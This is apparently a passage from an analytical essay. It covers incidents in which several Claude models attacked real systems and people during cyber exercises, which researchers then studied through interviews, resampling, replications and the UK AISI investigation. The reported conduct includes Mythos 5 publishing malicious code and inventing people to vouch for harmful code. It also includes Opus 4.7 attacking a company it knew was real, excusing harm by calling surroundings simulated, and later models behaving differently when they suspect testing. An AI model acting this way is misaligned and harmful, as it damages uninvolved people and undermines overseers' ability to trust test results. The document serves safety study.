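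The model avoided this conclusion by supposing a better simulation each time it met new realistic evidence. After finding many real web addresses, for example, it described its surroundings as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". The hypothesis of a simulation elaborate enough to predict every realistic detail, like Huemer's narrow vat hypothesis, has a much lower prior than the hypothesis of an ordinary sealed exercise. The model had good reason to be confident in the ordinary exercise, but it transferred that confidence to a copy of the internet that testers would find extraordinarily hard to build.

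### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs by showing other copies of the model each output from the run separately and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in 27%.

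Part of this gap may be justified. The copies saw none of the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Suppose a real system is four times as likely as a simulated one to produce a given output. After seeing that output, a copy that started at even odds should be 80% confident that the system is real, while a model that started at 100 to 1 against should be only about 4% confident. The two figures also measure different things, because the copies were asked directly, while the original model's comments on the subject were unprompted.

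As Mythos 5 saw more evidence that the internet was real, it became less likely to say that its actions might affect real systems. Even a model that started at odds of 100 to 1 against the internet being real should have become less sure of the simulation as that evidence accumulated. Anthropic stopped copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might have real effects. It said they might in about 88% of its answers shortly after it had committed to uploading the package, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package around action 1,400.

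The rate also changed sharply when nothing about the internet had changed. When a run becomes too long for a model to read at once, a summary replaces the earlier part. The rate fell to nearly zero after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second. Who reads an answer also has no bearing on whether the internet is real, yet Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read.

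### Going ahead at 5%

In one of these interviews, the model gave a 5% probability that its target was real. Anthropic's researchers reminded it that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It replied that the 5% had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less.

The question gave the model no new evidence about the internet. Lowering its estimate from 5% to between 1 and 2% would have been justified only by evidence about three to five times as likely in a simulation as on the real internet. This pattern was common. When the model admitted some possibility of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated in 56% of cases. It stopped or did less in 7%.

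Even the lower figure would hardly have justified the attack. By the b/(b + h) rule, an agent that sees a 5% chance that its world is real should go ahead only if the harm would be less than 19 times the benefit. At 1%, the limit is 99 times the benefit. The benefit here was solving an exercise, and the harm was putting malicious software on strangers' computers.

The model's plan was partly defensible, because its next step was only to open an account and it would stop if it met a genuine-looking identity check. It can be sensible to take a harmless step while waiting for more information. But this is safe only if the agent checks for that information before it takes the harmful step, and in the original run the model published the package without checking.

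### Changing the evidence

Interviews depend on a model's account of itself, so Anthropic also used *resampling*. Its researchers returned to a point in the run, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, they added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. This raised the share of continuations stating that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of continuations, a similar rate to when researchers added no signs or added signs of a simulation.

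If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought nothing was real, it should have done so less often when there were more signs that the environment was real. Perhaps the added signs raised its confidence that the environment was real only from, say, 1% to 5%, which could be enough to make it mention the possibility without changing its decision. That would explain the result but not excuse the decision, since a 5% chance was already too high to go ahead.

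The added signs also seem to have changed how the model described the network more than how it judged the harm. Researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, both at this point in the run and at an earlier one. Across the two points combined, the model acknowledged that they might in 10% of cases without the signs and 17% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

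When the researchers added a line to the model's last output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was neither an emulation nor a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of continuations, however, it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model therefore seems to have cared to some extent whether its target was real, but it held back only when there was no doubt. Because it had much more to lose than to gain, it should have gone ahead only if it was almost certain that the target was simulated.

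The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. Researchers inserted a message telling it to interact only with the systems named in its task. When the message came immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the message, 45% after two turns and 40% after three, even though it could still read the message. Anthropic suspects that the same tendency to continue affected how the model interpreted evidence.

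Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about these figures:

- AI graders classified most of the outputs, and its researchers couldn't check them all.
- An edited run can't reproduce the original conditions perfectly, and in longer continuations another Claude model invents the replies.
- Most of the earlier run stays in place, so the model may simply be continuing harmful behaviour that it finds there.
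- Changing the wording of a follow-up question can change the answer.

Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The 45% figure might therefore be quite wrong as an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would go ahead, but the finding that it stayed about the same across conditions is more reliable.

Researchers also examined the model's activations for signs that it privately doubted it was in a simulation. A tool that translates activations into sentences produced text suggesting the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

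The reasoning was persuasive, whatever its origin. A separate Claude model reviewed the run for dangerous behaviour and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### A replica of the whole internet

The internal research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, did test its surroundings. The exercise had automatically shut down the model's target, and the model reached the public internet while searching for it. It then wrote about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) about whether that internet was real.

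Its evidence was mixed. One certificate exactly matched the genuine, publicly listed one, but a well-known public file store seemed to be missing, and some replies arrived faster than the model thought a distant server could send them. This model too found the date suspicious, and it wondered whether it was in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". It concluded that someone had copied the entire internet. It then took some nearby machines for other contestants' targets and got into one that belonged to an unrelated company.

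Unlike Mythos 5, the model ran tests, which was a clear improvement, but it weighed the results unevenly. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model had judged during the run that only 31% did. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated.

Eventually the model recognised the name of a real company, said it was outside the exercise and stopped. In July Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign, noting that only the newest of its three models had stopped on its own. Replays make it look more like luck, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs that started from the same point. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, independent of what it had done before, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within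 a hundred. If its decisions were closely related, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

The company's name did matter, since the rate fell to zero when researchers replaced it with an invented one. The model stopped every time they inserted a statement into its reasoning saying that the company was real.

Another experiment suggests why the model so readily believed it was in a replica. Researchers changed the instructions so that it could end a task without penalty if an environment failure made the task impossible. It then always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original exercise didn't give it this option. It could continue without attacking real people only if the internet was simulated, so the belief was useful to it, and it also had some evidence that the belief was true.

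### Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its exercise used a made-up company with nearly the same name as a real one. After failing to solve the exercise, it found the real company's website, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway.

In follow-up interviews, the model agreed 89% of the time that the company was real, but also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It usually assumed the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When researchers asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's working system, the model always admitted that it had no such permission, though it had rarely raised the question itself.

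Adding more signs that the company was real made little difference. The model interacted with the company's system in about 69% of continuations without the added signs and 67% with them. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading of pages. A firm message from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

To avoid this attack, the model needed to ask whose system it was and what the owner had agreed to. Knowing for certain that the system was real wouldn't have been enough. On average, the model estimated a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. At that probability, the attack was worthwhile only if the harm to an uninvolved company was less than three times the benefit of solving the exercise.

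The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the set-up prevented it from stopping. It tried to stop seven more times later in the run. Meanwhile, it attacked outside machines that it mistook for part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others but considers it the least worrying, largely because the model had tried to stop.

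### A reasonable mistake or a reckless one

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values or conduct. It wrote that the false statement about internet access had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. Even then, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths to publish the package, regardless of what the model believed.

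A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still partly blamed the set-up, but also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it called these two faults *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*, and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

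The July account fits the beginning of the runs quite well, since anyone the organisers had told there was no internet would at first expect a simulation. But it never fitted Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real, and it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge real effects as the evidence for them grew.

Researchers may still disagree about how biased the reasoning was, or whether a model has beliefs at all. The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on either question, because publishing the package would have been a bad decision even if Mythos 5 had honestly and reasonably thought there was only a 5% chance that it was on the real internet.

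The bias may come partly from training. Many of the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so a model that concludes during training that it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it acted recklessly, dishonestly or destructively on fake websites or applications and excused this by saying that they were simulated. In one case, it bought tickets with a colleague's card because this was "a sandbox". The websites were fake, so the model was learning in a setting where its excuse was factually correct. The rate of such episodes fell during training, which counts against the idea that training was steadily rewarding them.

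Anthropic had also trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, another version trained with more such exercises had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now says leaving them out was a mistake.

It has also asked testers to phrase limits as instructions instead of facts. "You do not have internet access" becomes misleading if someone makes a mistake with the network, and it gives the model a reason to explain away what it sees. The model can follow "You should not access the internet" without knowing whether the internet it has found is real or simulated.

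Both of Anthropic's readings concern its own models. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR doesn't seem to have published findings on the four incidents by early November 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published a METR review of a different document, which they based solely on Anthropic's August report. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

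### Replications that really were simulations

A few runs aren't enough to measure how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built artificial versions of the incidents. In a capture-the-flag exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. But the rate was 22% for Opus 4.7, which is older than Mythos 5, so Anthropic's early suggestion that more advanced models respond better is too simple.

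In every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it reasoned as if the situation were fake in some way. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers and network were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models also caused severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

This time the models were right that the environment was simulated. Another AI system was inventing it as the run went on, and messages supposedly from people could read as if an AI model had written them. A model that attacks people because it correctly believes they are imaginary may not attack real ones. The AI system running the exercise also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns that the rates of such behaviour are probably higher than in a fixed environment.

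The real incidents make this less reassuring, because Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation when it was dealing with real organisations. If a model says this in both situations, a tester who hears it in a simulation can't conclude that the model would have behaved well in reality. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less often the model would say it in reality, which an artificial replication can't measure directly.

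### The British incident

A separate incident partly checks Anthropic's conclusions, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to add harmful code to a stranger's software project and invented people to vouch for it. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

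Here the model correctly inferred from the date that it was on the real internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that it was probably "actually in 2026" and that GitHub, which hosted the project, was real. But it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. Recognizing that the internet was real didn't stop the attack, because the model could still suppose that the people on it were simulated.

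In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the model for AISI in simulated versions of the original exercise. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model never gave incorrect reasons for thinking that a target was real. Careless reasoning would presumably produce some errors in both directions, so this is good evidence of bias.

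AISI's researchers also edited the summary of the model's earlier actions to make clear that its target was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The attack rate didn't fall. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the PyPI plan. The statement's position may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the latest output, and Anthropic's reminder about scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. The experiments also involved different attacks, and a model may find it easier to dismiss a statement about a person than one about a network.

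Mythos 5 was unusual even among Anthropic's models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the British incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This seems right for a model that gives the same excuse in reality. But assuming that a model behaves badly equally often in both settings would be too strict, because a model that really can tell them apart may have good reason to behave differently.

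### Better behaviour and more suspicion

Later models have done better in tests of this kind. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which were impossible to solve without going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside that area in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

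Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Suspicion could raise or lower the figures. Mythos 5 treated the idea that nothing was real as permission to do harm, but a model that thinks it is about to be judged may behave better than usual. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better for that reason, part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could disappear when it believes nobody is testing it.
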